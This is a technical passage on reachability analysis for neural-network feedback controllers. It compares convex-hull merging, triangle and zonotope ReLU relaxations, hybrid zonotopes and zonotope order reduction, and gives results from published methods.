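A verifier can stop the pieces from multiplying across control steps by starting each step with a single convex set. It can split at the unstable neurons as before and merge the pieces into a convex hull or a box at the end of the step. Or it can avoid splitting by enclosing the graph of each unstable neuron in a convex shape.

### Merging the pieces after each step

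The switching example of Xiang and colleagues has two state variables and four hidden neurons. Four lines divide a plane into at most 11 regions, so one step turns a convex set into at most 11 pieces. Without merging, ten steps could produce $11^{10}$ pieces, or about 26 billion. Replacing the pieces with their convex hull after every step limits the total over ten steps to 110.

The hull can gain corners at each step. The four lines cross a polygon's boundary at most eight times and cross one another at most six times. The loop's map is continuous and affine on each region, so every corner of the hull is the image of one of these crossings or of an original corner. One step therefore turns a polygon with $p$ corners into a hull with at most $p + 14$. Starting from a square, the hull has at most 144 corners after ten steps, which is easy to store. With more state variables, hulls are much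 harder to compute.

To compute a box instead, the verifier solves $2n$ linear programs per piece to find the smallest and largest value of each state variable, then keeps the extremes across all pieces. The box loses every relation between the variables, such as a car's speed being high only when the gap is wide.

Merging limits how much the number of pieces grows between steps, but not within a step. For a controller the size of an ACAS Xu network, the bound of about $10^{38}$ pieces applies to a single pass through the network, before the verifier can merge any of them.

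### The triangle relaxation

Relaxation avoids these pieces by never splitting. Let $z$ be the input of an unstable neuron and let $l < 0 < u$ be its smallest and largest values over the current set. The graph of $y = \max(0, z)$ consists of two segments, from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and from there to $(u, u)$. The smallest convex set that contains both is the triangle with these three corners, and its sides give three inequalities:

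$$y \ge 0, \qquad y \ge z, \qquad y \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In a star set, the neuron's input is $z = c_i + V_i\alpha$. The verifier introduces a new weight $\alpha_{m+1}$ for the output, sets entry $i$ of the centre and row $i$ of the basis matrix to zero, and adds a basis vector with a 1 in row $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The predicate gains the three inequalities, written in terms of the weights:

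$$-\alpha_{m+1} \le 0, \qquad V_i\alpha - \alpha_{m+1} \le -c_i, \qquad \alpha_{m+1} - \frac{u}{u-l}V_i\alpha \le \frac{u(c_i - l)}{u-l}.$$

The neuron's true output always satisfies these constraints, so the new star set is sound. In an example from Tran and colleagues, the input is $-1 + \alpha$ and ranges from $-3$ to 1. The new weight $\beta$ then satisfies $\beta \ge 0$, $\beta \ge -1 + \alpha$ and $\beta \le 0.5 + 0.25\alpha$.

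Antal and colleagues call this the least conservative over-approximation that convex linear constraints allow, which is true for the pair $(z, y)$ but not for the output together with all the state variables. For example, on the square $-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1$, a neuron with input $x_1 + x_2$ has inputs from $-2$ to 2. At the corner $(1, -1)$ the input is 0, and the triangle allows any output from 0 to 1. The convex hull of the neuron's graph over the whole square allows only the output 0 there, because a corner is not a convex combination of other points in the square. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, k-ReLU tightens the enclosure in a related way, by relaxing several neurons jointly.

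The triangle's area is $|l|u/2$, so it grows as the bounds $l$ and $u$ become looser. Loose bounds add states in a relaxation, whereas in exact splitting they only add computation time, because they lead to empty pieces that the verifier can discard. If the true range is $[-1, 1]$ but the verifier uses $[-2, 2]$, the area between the relaxation's lower and upper sides over the true range rises from 0.5 to 1.5.

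### The zonotope relaxation

A zonotope cannot contain a triangle exactly, since it must be symmetric and has no inequalities. The verifier can use a parallelogram instead, bounded above and below by two lines of slope $\lambda = u/(u-l)$. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is $y = \lambda z$. The output becomes

$$y = \lambda z + \mu + \mu\,\xi_{\text{new}}, \qquad \mu = \frac{u|l|}{2(u-l)}, \qquad -1 \le \xi_{\text{new}} \le 1.$$

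The verifier multiplies row $i$ of the existing generators by $\lambda$ and adds one generator of length $\mu$ along axis $i$. This step needs no constraints, so computing the next neuron's range still takes only a short sum. The parallelogram has width $u - l$ and height $2\mu$, so its area is $u|l|$, twice the triangle's area for any $l$ and $u$. Polynomial zonotopes, which can be curved, can use a quadratic function instead of the straight lines.

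### An example with area 0, 1 and 2

The drawing shows the loss for the pairs $(x, |x|)$ with $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. One neuron with output $y = \max(0, x)$ is enough to compute them, because $|x| = 2y - x$. Stars mark the exact set, the letter o marks the points that the triangle relaxation adds, and dots mark the further points that the zonotope relaxation adds.

```
 |x|
 1.0  *ooooooooooooooooooo*
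 0.8  ..*ooooooooooooooo*..
 0.6  ....*ooooooooooo*....
 0.4  ......*ooooooo*......
 0.2  ........*ooo*........
 0.0  ..........*..........
     -1         0         1   x
```

The exact method stores two segments, which have area 0. The triangle relaxation gives $0 \le y$, $x \le y$ and $y \le (x+1)/2$, a triangle of area ½. The map from $(x, y)$ to $(x, 2y - x)$ doubles areas, so the result is a triangle of area 1, with corners $(-1, 1)$, $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. This triangle is also the convex hull of the exact set.

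For the zonotope, $\lambda = \tfrac12$ and $\mu = \tfrac14$, so $y = \tfrac12 x + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14\xi$. The terms in $x$ cancel in $2y - x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\xi$, so the result is a rectangle of area 2, in which any $x$ can occur with any value of $|x|$ from 0 to 1. In this example, merging by hull gives the same set as the triangle relaxation, and merging by box gives the same set as the zonotope relaxation.

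Suppose the next state is $|x| - x$, whose true range is 0 to 2. The triangle gives this range exactly, because a linear function has the same minimum and maximum on a set and on its convex hull. The rectangle gives $-1$ to 2. The triangle's extra area matters when an unsafe region lies inside it, for example a small disc around $(0, 0.7)$, or when a later neuron bends the set again.

With several neurons, the hull and the triangle relaxation generally differ, and the hull is never larger. The relaxed set is convex and contains every state the loop can reach from the current set, so it also contains the hull of those states. At later steps, the relaxation starts from a set at least as large as the one used when merging by hull, so the relaxed set still contains the hull. Relaxing neurons takes less computation than merging by hull but is less precise.

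The zonotope's extra area per neuron can make a large difference across a whole network. Tran and colleagues checked two safety properties on all 45 ACAS Xu networks, and the exact star method found 42 networks safe for each property.

| Method | Property 3: proved safe | Time (s) | Property 4: proved safe | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star sets | 42 | 1,371 | 42 | 470 |
| Star sets with triangles | 29 | 52 | 32 | 19 |
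| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The triangle relaxation proves roughly 70 percent of what the exact method can prove, in about 4 percent of the time. Zonotopes are even faster but prove almost nothing on these inputs. These results come from single passes through a network, so they don't include the over-approximation error that builds up over many control steps.

### Growth that is additive but does not stop

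Splitting an unstable neuron can double the number of pieces, whereas the triangle relaxation keeps one star set and adds one variable and three inequalities to it. If 100 neurons are unstable at each of 50 control steps, splitting could produce up to $2^{5000}$ pieces, while the relaxed star set gains 5,000 variables and 15,000 inequalities. Written out in full, its inequality matrix has at least 75 million entries, although many are zero.

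The verifier must also compute lower and upper bounds for every neuron that a quick estimate cannot prove stable. For the 5,000 unstable neurons alone, this means solving 10,000 linear programs, the last of which include nearly all the variables and inequalities accumulated by then. The number of unstable neurons can also rise, because a looser set makes a neuron's input range more likely to include both negative and positive values. Zonotopes avoid the linear programs but still gain 5,000 generators, an order of 2,500 for two state variables.

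Growth is additive only in a suitable representation. *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis* (2021) points out that relaxation replaces exponentially many sets with one but doubles the number of corners with each relaxed neuron. A verifier that stores corners would therefore have about a million times as many after relaxing 20 neurons.

### The constrained-zonotope method of Zhang and Xu

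Zhang and Xu implement both the exact computation and the triangle relaxation with constrained zonotopes. The exact algorithm is the star-set splitting algorithm in another notation.

The over-approximate algorithm keeps one constrained zonotope. Since this representation has equations but no inequalities, each side of the triangle needs a slack factor, an extra factor that takes up the difference between the two sides of an inequality. The verifier writes the neuron's output as $y = u\xi_a$ and adds three equations:

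$$\xi_a + \xi_b = 1,$$
$$y - z = (u-l)(1 - \xi_c),$$
$$(u-l)\xi_a - z = -u - (u-l)\xi_d.$$

Since $\xi_b \le 1$, the first equation implies $\xi_a \ge 0$ and hence $y \ge 0$. Similarly, the second equation implies $y \ge z$ because $\xi_c \le 1$. In the third, $\xi_d \ge -1$ makes the right-hand side at most $-l$, which gives the top side of the triangle. The opposite bounds on the slack factors exclude no points of the triangle.

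Each unstable neuron therefore adds four factors and three equations, while a star set needs one weight and three inequalities for the same triangle. In the example with 100 unstable neurons at each of 50 steps, the constrained zonotope gains 20,000 factors and 15,000 equations. Zhang and Xu suggest order reduction when the representation grows too large.

They test both algorithms on a double integrator, a standard plant in which the control input acts as an acceleration:

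$$x_{t+1} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix} x_t + \begin{bmatrix} 0.5 \\ 1 \end{bmatrix} u_t.$$

The table gives results for five steps, with initial positions from 2.5 to 3 and initial velocities from $-0.25$ to 0.25. The error is the difference in size between the computed and exact sets at the last step, as a ratio. Reach-LP is the method of Everett and colleagues, and Reach-SDP is an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation that needs more computation. The partitioned versions divide the initial set into smaller parts.

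| Method | Run time (s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact constrained zonotopes | 1.214 | 0 |
| Constrained zonotopes with triangles | 0.320 | 0.8 |
| Reach-LP | 0.031 | 330 |
| Reach-LP, partitioned | 0.891 | 19 |
| Reach-SDP | 56.03 | 207 |
| Reach-SDP, partitioned | 2,048.89 | 11 |

The triangle relaxation takes about a quarter of the exact method's time. Partitioned Reach-LP takes almost three times as long as the relaxation, and its error is more than twenty times as large. When Zhang and Xu place an unsafe region near the reachable sets, only their two methods prove the loop safe.

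Perhaps surprisingly, the exact method is 46 times as fast as Reach-SDP. But the comparison covers only five steps from a small initial set, which gives the pieces little time to multiply, so we cannot infer how the exact method would perform over 50 steps. Zhang and Xu also apply constrained zonotopes to a nonlinear oscillator, but only for two steps.

### Enclosures of fixed size

Reach-LP stops the growth by fixing the directions of the sides. The user chooses these directions, given by the matrix $H$ in $\{x : Hx \le f\}$, before the computation starts, and the verifier recomputes only the offsets $f$ at each step. Such a set is a template polytope, and a box is the simplest case. Everett and colleagues demonstrate the method on a system with 270 state variables, for which a box takes 540 numbers at every step.

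To move a side with direction $h$ forward by one step, they proceed as follows.

1. Use CROWN, a method for bounding neural networks, to find two affine functions of the state that bound each control input from below and above over the current set.
2. In the expression for $h^\top x_{t+1}$, replace each control input by its upper bound if its coefficient is positive and by its lower bound otherwise. Also insert the worst disturbance. The result is an affine function $Mx + n$ of the current state.
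3. Maximise this function over the current set to obtain the new offset.

For a general template, the last step is a linear program. For a box with centre $\mathring{x}$ and half-widths $\epsilon_k$, it reduces to the formula $M\mathring{x} + n + \sum_k |M_k|\epsilon_k$, which partly explains the run time of 0.031 seconds. The affine bounds relate the control to the state within the step, but only the offsets are kept afterwards.

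Some of the looseness comes from the affine bounds. In the earlier loop $x_{t+1} = x_t - \max(0, x_t)$, starting from $[-1, 1]$, the next state is at most 0. Bounding it from above requires a lower bound on the neuron's output $y$. The bound $y \ge x_t$ gives $x_{t+1} \le 0$, but $y \ge 0$ gives only $x_{t+1} \le x_t \le 1$. CROWN allows several slopes for the lower bound but uses one at a time, whereas the triangle relaxation includes both bounds.

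The fixed shape causes a further loss even if the analysis treats the network exactly. The plant described earlier rotates the state by one radian and shrinks it by 10 percent at each step. A box around the rotated square is $0.9(\cos 1 + \sin 1) \approx 1.24$ times as wide as the previous box. After ten steps, the true square has shrunk to 35 percent of its original width, but the box is almost nine times as wide as it was at the start. This repeated loss is called the wrapping effect.

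Everett and colleagues recover precision by dividing the initial set into cells, computing the reachable sets of each cell separately and taking their union. A uniform grid quickly requires too much computation, since ten intervals for each of six state variables make a million cells. Their greedy version simulates sample trajectories and repeatedly halves the cell whose computed set extends furthest beyond the samples. They report five times less conservatism than Reach-SDP in 150 times less computation time. In Zhang and Xu's runs, partitioned Reach-LP had about 11 times less error than Reach-SDP and was 63 times as fast, which supports the direction of the claim but not the exact figures. Partitioning again produces a union of many sets, but the user can choose the number of sets.

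A verifier can choose better directions instead of adding cells. *Automated Reachability Analysis of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Adaptive Polytopes* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2022) distinguishes the error caused by a badly shaped template from the error in propagating a set through the network. Its method derives new directions at each step from the layers' weight matrices. For an affine map with an invertible matrix $W$, the directions $H$ become $HW^{-1}$, which are the directions of the true image's sides. For the rotating plant, these directions turn with the square, so the wrapping effect disappears. For other matrices, the method uses the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse, and adds directions where a layer widens. Each ReLU layer also contributes one direction per neuron. To keep the number small, the algorithm drops any direction within about 11 degrees of another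 (a cosine above 0.98).

Entesari and Fazlyab also compute the offsets differently. They maximise each direction over the initial set, through all the steps up to the current one, rather than over the previous polytope, so the excess at one step does not enter the next. But the network to analyse becomes deeper with every step, and the algorithm has to keep dividing the initial box until its upper and lower bounds on the maximum are close enough.

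On a double integrator, this took 9.96 seconds, compared with 1.08 for greedily partitioned Reach-LP, and required 74 maximisations instead of 24. On a quadrotor with six state variables, 12 steps took 214 seconds, compared with 19. The computed sets were visibly tighter in the double-integrator test and stayed close to the true ones for the quadrotor. But the quadrotor's initial box was only 0.0002 to 0.1 wide, depending on the direction. Entesari and Fazlyab acknowledge that the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Even with perfect offsets, a polytope cannot be smaller than the convex hull of the reachable set.

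### Relaxing only some neurons

A verifier can compute a set smaller than the convex hull if it keeps some neurons exact. The area of a neuron's relaxation triangle, $|l|u/2$, is a simple measure of how much the relaxation adds. The area is 0.025 for a neuron with inputs from $-0.01$ to 5, and 4.5 for one with inputs from $-3$ to 3. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, rank the unstable neurons of all layers by this area and relax only some of them. They store the others exactly with binary variables in a hybrid zonotope, up to a limit that the user sets. If the limit covers every unstable neuron, the computed set is exact.

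## Exact sets stored with binary variables

A hybrid zonotope stores a union of convex pieces as one object. It is a constrained zonotope with extra factors that can only be $-1$ or $1$:

$$\{c + G_c\xi + G_b\beta : -1 \le \xi_i \le 1,\ \beta_j \in \{-1, 1\},\ F_c\xi + F_b\beta = b\}.$$

The columns of $G_c$ are the continuous generators, and those of $G_b$ are the binary generators. Fixing every entry of $\beta$ leaves a constrained zonotope, which may be empty. A hybrid zonotope with $n_b$ binary factors is therefore a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ convex pieces. The pieces share the same matrices, so the verifier stores them only once.

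### The graph of one ReLU

Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues show in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* how to write a neuron in this form. Suppose the neuron's input $z$ lies between $-a$ and $a$. The graph of $y = \max(0, z)$ is then the set of points

$$z = \tfrac{a}{2}(\xi_1 + \xi_2), \qquad y = \tfrac{a}{2}(1 + \xi_1),$$

whose factors satisfy

$$\xi_1 + \xi_2 = \xi_3 + \xi_4 + 2\beta, \qquad 1 + \xi_1 = \xi_3 + \beta.$$

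Without the two equations, the points $(z, y)$ fill a parallelogram with corners $(-a, 0)$, $(0, 0)$, $(a, a)$ and $(0, a)$. The graph of the neuron is two sides of this parallelogram, and the binary factor selects one of them. If $\beta = -1$, then $\xi_3 = 2 + \xi_1$, which is possible only for $\xi_1 = -1$, so $y = 0$ and $z$ ranges from $-a$ to 0. If $\beta = 1$, then $\xi_3 = \xi_1$ and $\xi_2 = \xi_4 + 2$, which is possible only for $\xi_2 = 1$, so $y = z$ and $z$ ranges from 0 to $a$. One neuron therefore uses four continuous factors, one binary factor and two equations.

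If $\beta$ may take any value between $-1$ and $1$, the equations only require $\xi_1 \le \xi_2$. This is the same as $y \le (z + a)/2$, the top side of the triangle relaxation for inputs between $-a$ and $a$. The exact graph and the triangle relaxation therefore differ only in whether $\beta$ is binary or continuous.

### Joining the network to the current set

The graph $\Gamma$ of the whole network contains every pair $(x, \pi(x))$. To build it, the verifier adds one equation per neuron, which sets the neuron's input equal to the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. A network with $n_N$ neurons thus needs $4n_N$ continuous factors, $n_N$ binary factors and $3n_N$ equations.

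A generalised intersection then selects the pairs whose state lies in the current reachable set $R_k$:

$$\Gamma \cap_{[I\ 0]} R_k = \{(x, u) \in \Gamma : x \in R_k\}.$$

Computing the next reachable set takes no optimisation. The verifier keeps the factors and equations of both $R_k$ and the set of state-control pairs, and adds $n$ equations, one per state variable, that make the state in the pair equal to the state in $R_k$. It then multiplies the result by $[A\ B]$ to get the next reachable set. This set is exact because each control value stays paired with the state that produced it.

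The one-variable loop $x_{t+1} = x_t - \max(0, x_t)$ again serves as an example, with initial states $x_0 = \xi_0$ between $-1$ and 1, and $a = 1$. The intersection adds the equation $\xi_0 = (\xi_1 + \xi_2)/2$, and the next state is $z - y = (\xi_2 - 1)/2$. When $\beta = 1$, $\xi_2$ must be 1, so the next state is 0. When $\beta = -1$, the next state ranges from $-1$ to 0. Splitting produces the same two pieces, but here the verifier does not have to separate them.

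### Linear growth, and when it fails

The intersection is repeated at every control step. Ortiz and colleagues prove that each step adds $4n_N$ continuous generators, $n_N$ binary generators and $n + 3n_N$ equations, however many pieces the set already has. For a loop with six state variables and 100 neurons, 50 steps add 20,000 continuous generators, 5,000 binary generators and 15,300 equations. The resulting set can have up to $2^{5000}$ convex pieces, or about $10^{1505}$. In their worked examples, Ortiz and colleagues also count $n$ continuous generators per step for the network's input box, which would add 300 here. Their theorem omits these.

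The equations' coefficient matrix has more than 380 million entries, but most are zero. If the 100 neurons form two layers of 50, each step adds about 4,100 nonzero coefficients, so the full representation has roughly 207,000.

This linear growth depends on how the sets are joined, and not all constructions of hybrid zonotopes have it. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2022) cuts the set in two at each unstable neuron and takes the union of the halves. Each half keeps a copy of every existing binary factor, and the union adds one more to choose between the halves, so $n_b$ becomes $2n_b + 1$. After 20 unstable neurons, the set can have 1,048,575 binary generators, compared with 20 when using the network's graph. By Zhang and Xu's count, the number of continuous generators grows even faster, on the order of $4^{n_N}$.

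Robbins, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid System Planning using a Mixed-Integer ADMM Heuristic and Hybrid Zonotopes*, find a milder version of the same problem in piecewise affine systems, which follow a different affine map in each region of the state space. An older method describes all regions with one system of inequalities and auxiliary variables. At every step, it writes these inequalities in terms of all the factors accumulated so far. Step $k$ therefore adds a number of nonzero coefficients proportional to $k$, and the total over $N$ steps grows like $N^2$. Robbins and colleagues instead build the graph of the whole system and intersect it with the current set. The next state then depends only on the factors of the newest copy of the graph, so each step adds a fixed number of coefficients and memory grows like $N$. Ortiz and colleagues' method has the same structure.

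The older method grows quadratically only in the worst case. Its growth is also linear if the current state affects the next one only through the auxiliary variables. The paper's example, a system with two state variables that spirals towards one of two equilibria, meets this condition. The table gives the sizes after 15 steps. The "condensed" and "sharp" unions are two ways of combining the regions' graphs.

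| Method | Continuous generators | Binary generators | Equations | Nonzero coefficients in the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 182 | 15 | 150 | 692 |
| Graph, condensed union | 92 | 30 | 75 | 442 |
| Graph, sharp union | 122 | 30 | 105 | 502 |

The graph methods need about a third fewer coefficients than the older method but twice as many binary factors, because they use one factor per region instead of one per step. For a neural controller, using one binary factor per region could require a lot of computation. The van der Pol network described earlier has 40 neurons but 248 regions.

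The graph approach extends to nonlinear plants, though the sets are no longer exact. Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, break the plant's equations into functions of one or two variables and cover each function's graph with small polytopes. For an inverted pendulum, the functions are the sine and cosine of the angle and the product of the cosine with the angular velocity. Covering functions of at most two variables avoids a grid over the whole state space, whose size would grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The verifier builds the closed loop's graph once and reuses it at every step, so memory again grows linearly with the number of steps. The reachable set has to stay inside the region the graph covers, which is chosen in advance.

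### Where the exponential computation goes

The verifier can store $2^{5000}$ potential pieces without checking which of them are empty, but it has to check when it uses the set. To verify safety at one step, it intersects the reachable set with the unsafe set and tests whether the intersection is empty. The test minimises the largest $|\xi_i|$ over all solutions of the intersection's equations in which every $\beta_j$ is $-1$ or $1$. The intersection is nonempty exactly when this minimum is at most 1.

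This is a mixed-integer linear program, a linear program in which some variables can take only discrete values. Such problems are NP-hard in general, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Checking safety over $T$ steps requires solving $T$ of these programs. Finding the smallest and largest values of one state variable requires two more, and checking whether the set lies inside a target region requires another. Plotting the set requires finding every combination of binary factors that satisfies the equations.

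Solvers usually work by branch and bound:

1. Let all binary factors vary continuously between $-1$ and $1$, and solve the resulting linear program.
2. If it has no solution, the set is empty and the search ends.
3. If it has a solution in which every binary factor is already $-1$ or $1$, the set contains a real point and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, fix one binary factor to $-1$ in one copy of the problem and to $1$ in another, and treat each copy in the same way.

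For a safety check, the linear program in step 1 is the triangle relaxation of every neuron over all control steps. If the relaxed set doesn't intersect the unsafe set, this single linear program proves safety. Otherwise, the solver starts splitting neurons, as the star-set algorithm does, and in the worst case it examines all $2^{n_b}$ combinations. Its advantage over the star-set algorithm is that it splits only where the relaxation is inconclusive.

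How much the solver splits depends on how tight the relaxation is, and therefore on the input ranges used for the neurons. Suppose we want to know whether the tent map sends any state in $[0,1]$ to a state above 1.2. With the neurons' true input ranges, $[0,1]$ and $[-\tfrac12,\tfrac12]$, the relaxed next state is at most 1, so one linear program is enough. If the graph uses $a = 1$ for both neurons, the relaxation allows a next state of 1.5, and the solver has to branch. Loose ranges leave the stored set exact but can make it slower to query.

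Zhang and Xu state a theorem that relaxing all binary factors in the sets built by their 2022 algorithm gives exactly the convex hull, which is the tightest possible convex relaxation. This is true for the union of two convex pieces, but it can fail when another neuron cuts the union again. Suppose two neurons receive the same input, between $-1$ and 1. Their true outputs are always equal, so the exact set is the segment from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, which is its own convex hull. After the first neuron, the relaxation allows an output of $\tfrac12$ at input 0, because it averages output 0 at input $-1$ with output 1 at input 1. The second neuron has output 0 at input 0, so the relaxed set contains $(\tfrac12, 0)$, which is not on the segment. Robbins and colleagues likewise note that a relaxation equal to the hull may no longer equal it after an intersection.

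### Does this avoid the explosion?

It does for storage. For computation, the best evidence is the number of combinations of binary factors that satisfy the equations, which Ortiz and colleagues report for three sets. These are the graph of a network trained to approximate $\cos x_1 + \sin x_2$, the graph of a controller for the double integrator, and a set that describes the controlled loop over five steps. The loop starts from the same small initial set that Zhang and Xu used to compare their constrained-zonotope methods with Reach-LP.

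| Set | Binary factors | Possible combinations | Feasible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function approximation | 40 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ | 829 |
| Controller, one pass | 12 | 4,096 | 32 |
| Closed loop, five steps | 60 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 8 |

Almost all combinations are empty, which should help a solver that can discard them in large groups. But this also weakens the case for hybrid zonotopes in these examples, because a list of eight star sets with two weights each would describe the closed loop's reachable set after five steps and could be checked with ordinary linear programs. Hybrid zonotopes have a clear advantage only if the list becomes too long to store but the solver can still answer the question without going through most of it.

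After 50 steps, the tent map's hybrid zonotope has 100 binary factors and represents about $10^{15}$ nonempty pieces. The solver needs to find only one suitable point to show that a state above 0.9 is reachable, but it still has to produce all 512 intervals counted earlier to list every initial state that leads above 0.9 after ten steps.

Solver times would be a more direct test, but Ortiz and colleagues do not give any. Munhoz Arfvidsson, Hadjiloizou and colleagues (*pyspect*, 2025) report a time for a related problem without a neural network. They compute the states from which a vehicle can stay on a 100-metre stretch of road for 40 seconds, with a control step of half a second. The hybrid zonotope has 559 continuous generators and 478 equations and takes less than 0.03 seconds to compute, compared with about 0.24 seconds for a grid-based method. It needs no binary factors because the plant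 is linear and the requirement is convex. This result shows that building a large set can be very fast, but it is little evidence of how long mixed-integer queries take. Munhoz Arfvidsson and colleagues warn that practical use often requires partial enumeration and mixed-integer programs to keep the growth under control.

There is therefore good evidence that hybrid zonotopes avoid exponential storage, but not that they avoid exponential computation for neural feedback loops over long horizons.

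### Exact for some neurons, relaxed for the rest

A verifier can limit the worst case by limiting the number of binary factors. Zhang and Xu's 2026 method does this for recurrent networks, whose hidden layers also receive their own outputs from the previous time step. In their loops, one recurrent network is the controller and another models the plant.

The method first computes a range $[l, u]$ for every neuron at every time step. Computing exact ranges would require solving two mixed-integer programs per neuron, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN, which gives looser but still valid ranges. The method then keeps binary factors for the $N_b$ unstable neurons with the largest relaxation triangles and gives the other unstable neurons continuous factors. It ranks neurons across all layers and time steps together, whereas most earlier methods choose the neurons to relax one layer at a time. Because the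 ranking is fixed, raising $N_b$ only makes more neurons exact, so the computed set never grows.

If $N_t$ neurons are unstable up to step $t$, the method adds $5N_t - N_b$ continuous generators, $N_b$ binary generators and $3N_t$ equations. A relaxed neuron takes as many factors as an exact one, so relaxation saves no memory and only reduces the number of combinations a solver may have to check. With 5,000 unstable neurons and $N_b = 20$, the set would have 24,980 continuous generators, 20 binary generators and 15,000 equations. The solver would have to check at most $2^{20}$ combinations, about a million, instead of $2^{5000}$, but each linear program would still be large.

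The score is easy to compute but has weaknesses. It does not measure how strongly a neuron affects the state, so a neuron with a large triangle and almost no influence on the output can take up a binary factor. It also depends on how the weights are scaled. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged but multiplies the score by 100. Zhang and Xu note that other rankings from the verification literature could replace it.

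The method is tested on two small systems. The first is a double integrator modelled by a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons. Its reachable set at step 5, plotted for five values of $N_b$, shrinks as $N_b$ increases. The second system has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables. Its plant network has four hidden neurons and its controller network has eight. The number of unstable neurons rises from 3 at step 2 to 9 at step 5. The sets are exact with $N_b = 9$ and visibly larger with $N_b = 2$.

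The paper gives no run times or numerical measure of tightness, so readers cannot tell how much precision each binary factor adds or how much computation it requires. Nine unstable neurons allow at most 512 combinations, which a verifier could check one by one. The examples confirm that the method works as intended, but they are too small to show whether it helps on loops where exact computation is infeasible.

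The verifier can also use the stored set to work backwards from an unsafe region to the initial states that lead to it. The set contains pairs of initial and later states, so the verifier selects the pairs whose later state is in the unsafe region and keeps their initial states. Zhang and Xu do this for the two carts over five steps. If some neurons are relaxed, the result may also include safe initial states.

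### Removing redundant generators and equations

The count in the growth theorem includes every neuron, even those that are stable over the current set. If a neuron's input lies between 1 and 3, its binary factor must be 1 and its output equals its input. The verifier can remove the neuron's five factors and three equations and pass the input on directly. It can identify many such neurons from CROWN's ranges, without a mixed-integer program. In the two-cart example, the networks have 12 hidden neurons and run for four steps up to step 5, but only nine binary factors remain.

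A binary factor is also unnecessary if it always equals another one, for example because two neurons always switch together, but this redundancy is harder to find. The double-integrator loop has 60 binary factors but only eight feasible combinations, which three binary factors could encode. Zhang and Xu describe an earlier method that looks for redundant binary factors among the feasible combinations. But finding these combinations is a mixed-integer problem, so the reduction requires some of the computation it is meant to save. The method also leaves the set unchanged, so it can't remove a factor that separates two different pieces. Removing more binary factors requires making them continuous, which adds states to the set.

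The verifier can sometimes merge continuous generators without changing the set. Each continuous factor has a column in $G_c$ and a column in $F_c$, which can be stacked into one column. If the stacked columns of two factors are parallel, the verifier can replace both factors with one whose stacked column is their sum, after reversing one column if they point in opposite directions. All pieces of a hybrid zonotope share the same continuous generators, so one merge simplifies every piece.

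The verifier can also remove a continuous generator and an equation together by solving the equation for one factor and substituting the result everywhere else. This removes the factor's limits of $-1$ and $1$, so the set may grow unless the remaining constraints imply those limits. In the graph of a single ReLU, eliminating $\xi_3$ leaves $\xi_1$ and $\xi_2$ unrestricted when $\beta = -1$. The inactive side of the graph then becomes the whole parallelogram, with area $a^2$. The triangle relaxation has half that area, so removing a badly chosen continuous factor can add more states than making the binary factor continuous.

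## Reducing the number of zonotope generators

A plain zonotope has no equations or binary factors, so only its generators accumulate. At any step, a verifier can apply order reduction, which encloses the zonotope in another one with fewer generators. The new zonotope contains extra states unless the removed generators were redundant. Order reduction is useful because the computation that zonotope algorithms need depends strongly on the order (Kopetzki, Schürmann and Althoff, 2017, *Methods for order reduction of zonotopes*).

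### Where the generators come from

In each control step of a loop with a nonlinear plant, a zonotope gains one generator per state variable from the disturbance box, one per state variable from the box that covers the linearisation error, and one from relaxing each unstable neuron. With six state variables and 100 unstable neurons, it gains 112 generators per step. A zonotope that starts as a box has 5,606 generators after 50 steps, an order of about 934.

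The number of generators grows faster if the plant's matrix is uncertain. *Robust Explicit Model Predictive Control for Hybrid Linear Systems with Parameter Uncertainties* (Balakhnov, Savin and Klimchik, 2023) writes such a matrix as $A_0 + \beta_1 A_1 + \dots + \beta_p A_p$, where each $\beta_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. To enclose the product of this matrix and a zonotope with $m$ generators, it multiplies every $A_i$ by the centre and every generator, which gives $m + p(m+1)$ generators. With two uncertain parameters, 10 generators become 32 after one step and 98 after two, even without a disturbance.

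The verifier can remove some of this growth without losing precision by adding parallel generators together, as in a hybrid zonotope. In a loop with a single control input and an affine plant, this removes almost all the generators that come from neurons. A relaxed neuron's new factor affects the next state only through the control input, so its generator is a multiple of the single column of $B$. The 100 neuron generators are therefore parallel and merge into one. The disturbance box and the linearisation box also merge, because both have generators along the coordinate axes. Each step then adds seven generators instead of 112, and the zonotope has 356 after 50 steps.

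Generators from different steps usually cannot be merged, because the plant's matrix has changed the direction of the older ones. Raghuraman and Koeln treat two generators as parallel if the cosine of the angle between them is within a small tolerance of 1. But if the two are not exactly parallel, their sum spans a smaller set than they do separately, so a verifier that computes an over-approximation has to enlarge the result to cover what was lost.

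### Boxing the surplus

After the exact merges, the verifier has to approximate. Researchers have proposed many methods for this, and *A comparison of zonotope order reduction techniques* (2018) compares them. The oldest methods, which also take the least computation, put a box around some of the generators. To go from $h$ generators to $h'$ in $n$ dimensions, the verifier proceeds as follows.

1. Compute a score for each generator.
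2. Set aside the $h - h' + n$ generators with the lowest scores. These are the surplus.
3. Add up the absolute values of the surplus generators, coordinate by coordinate, to get the half-widths $r_1, \dots, r_n$ of a box.
4. Replace the surplus by $n$ generators, one of length $r_k$ along each axis $k$.

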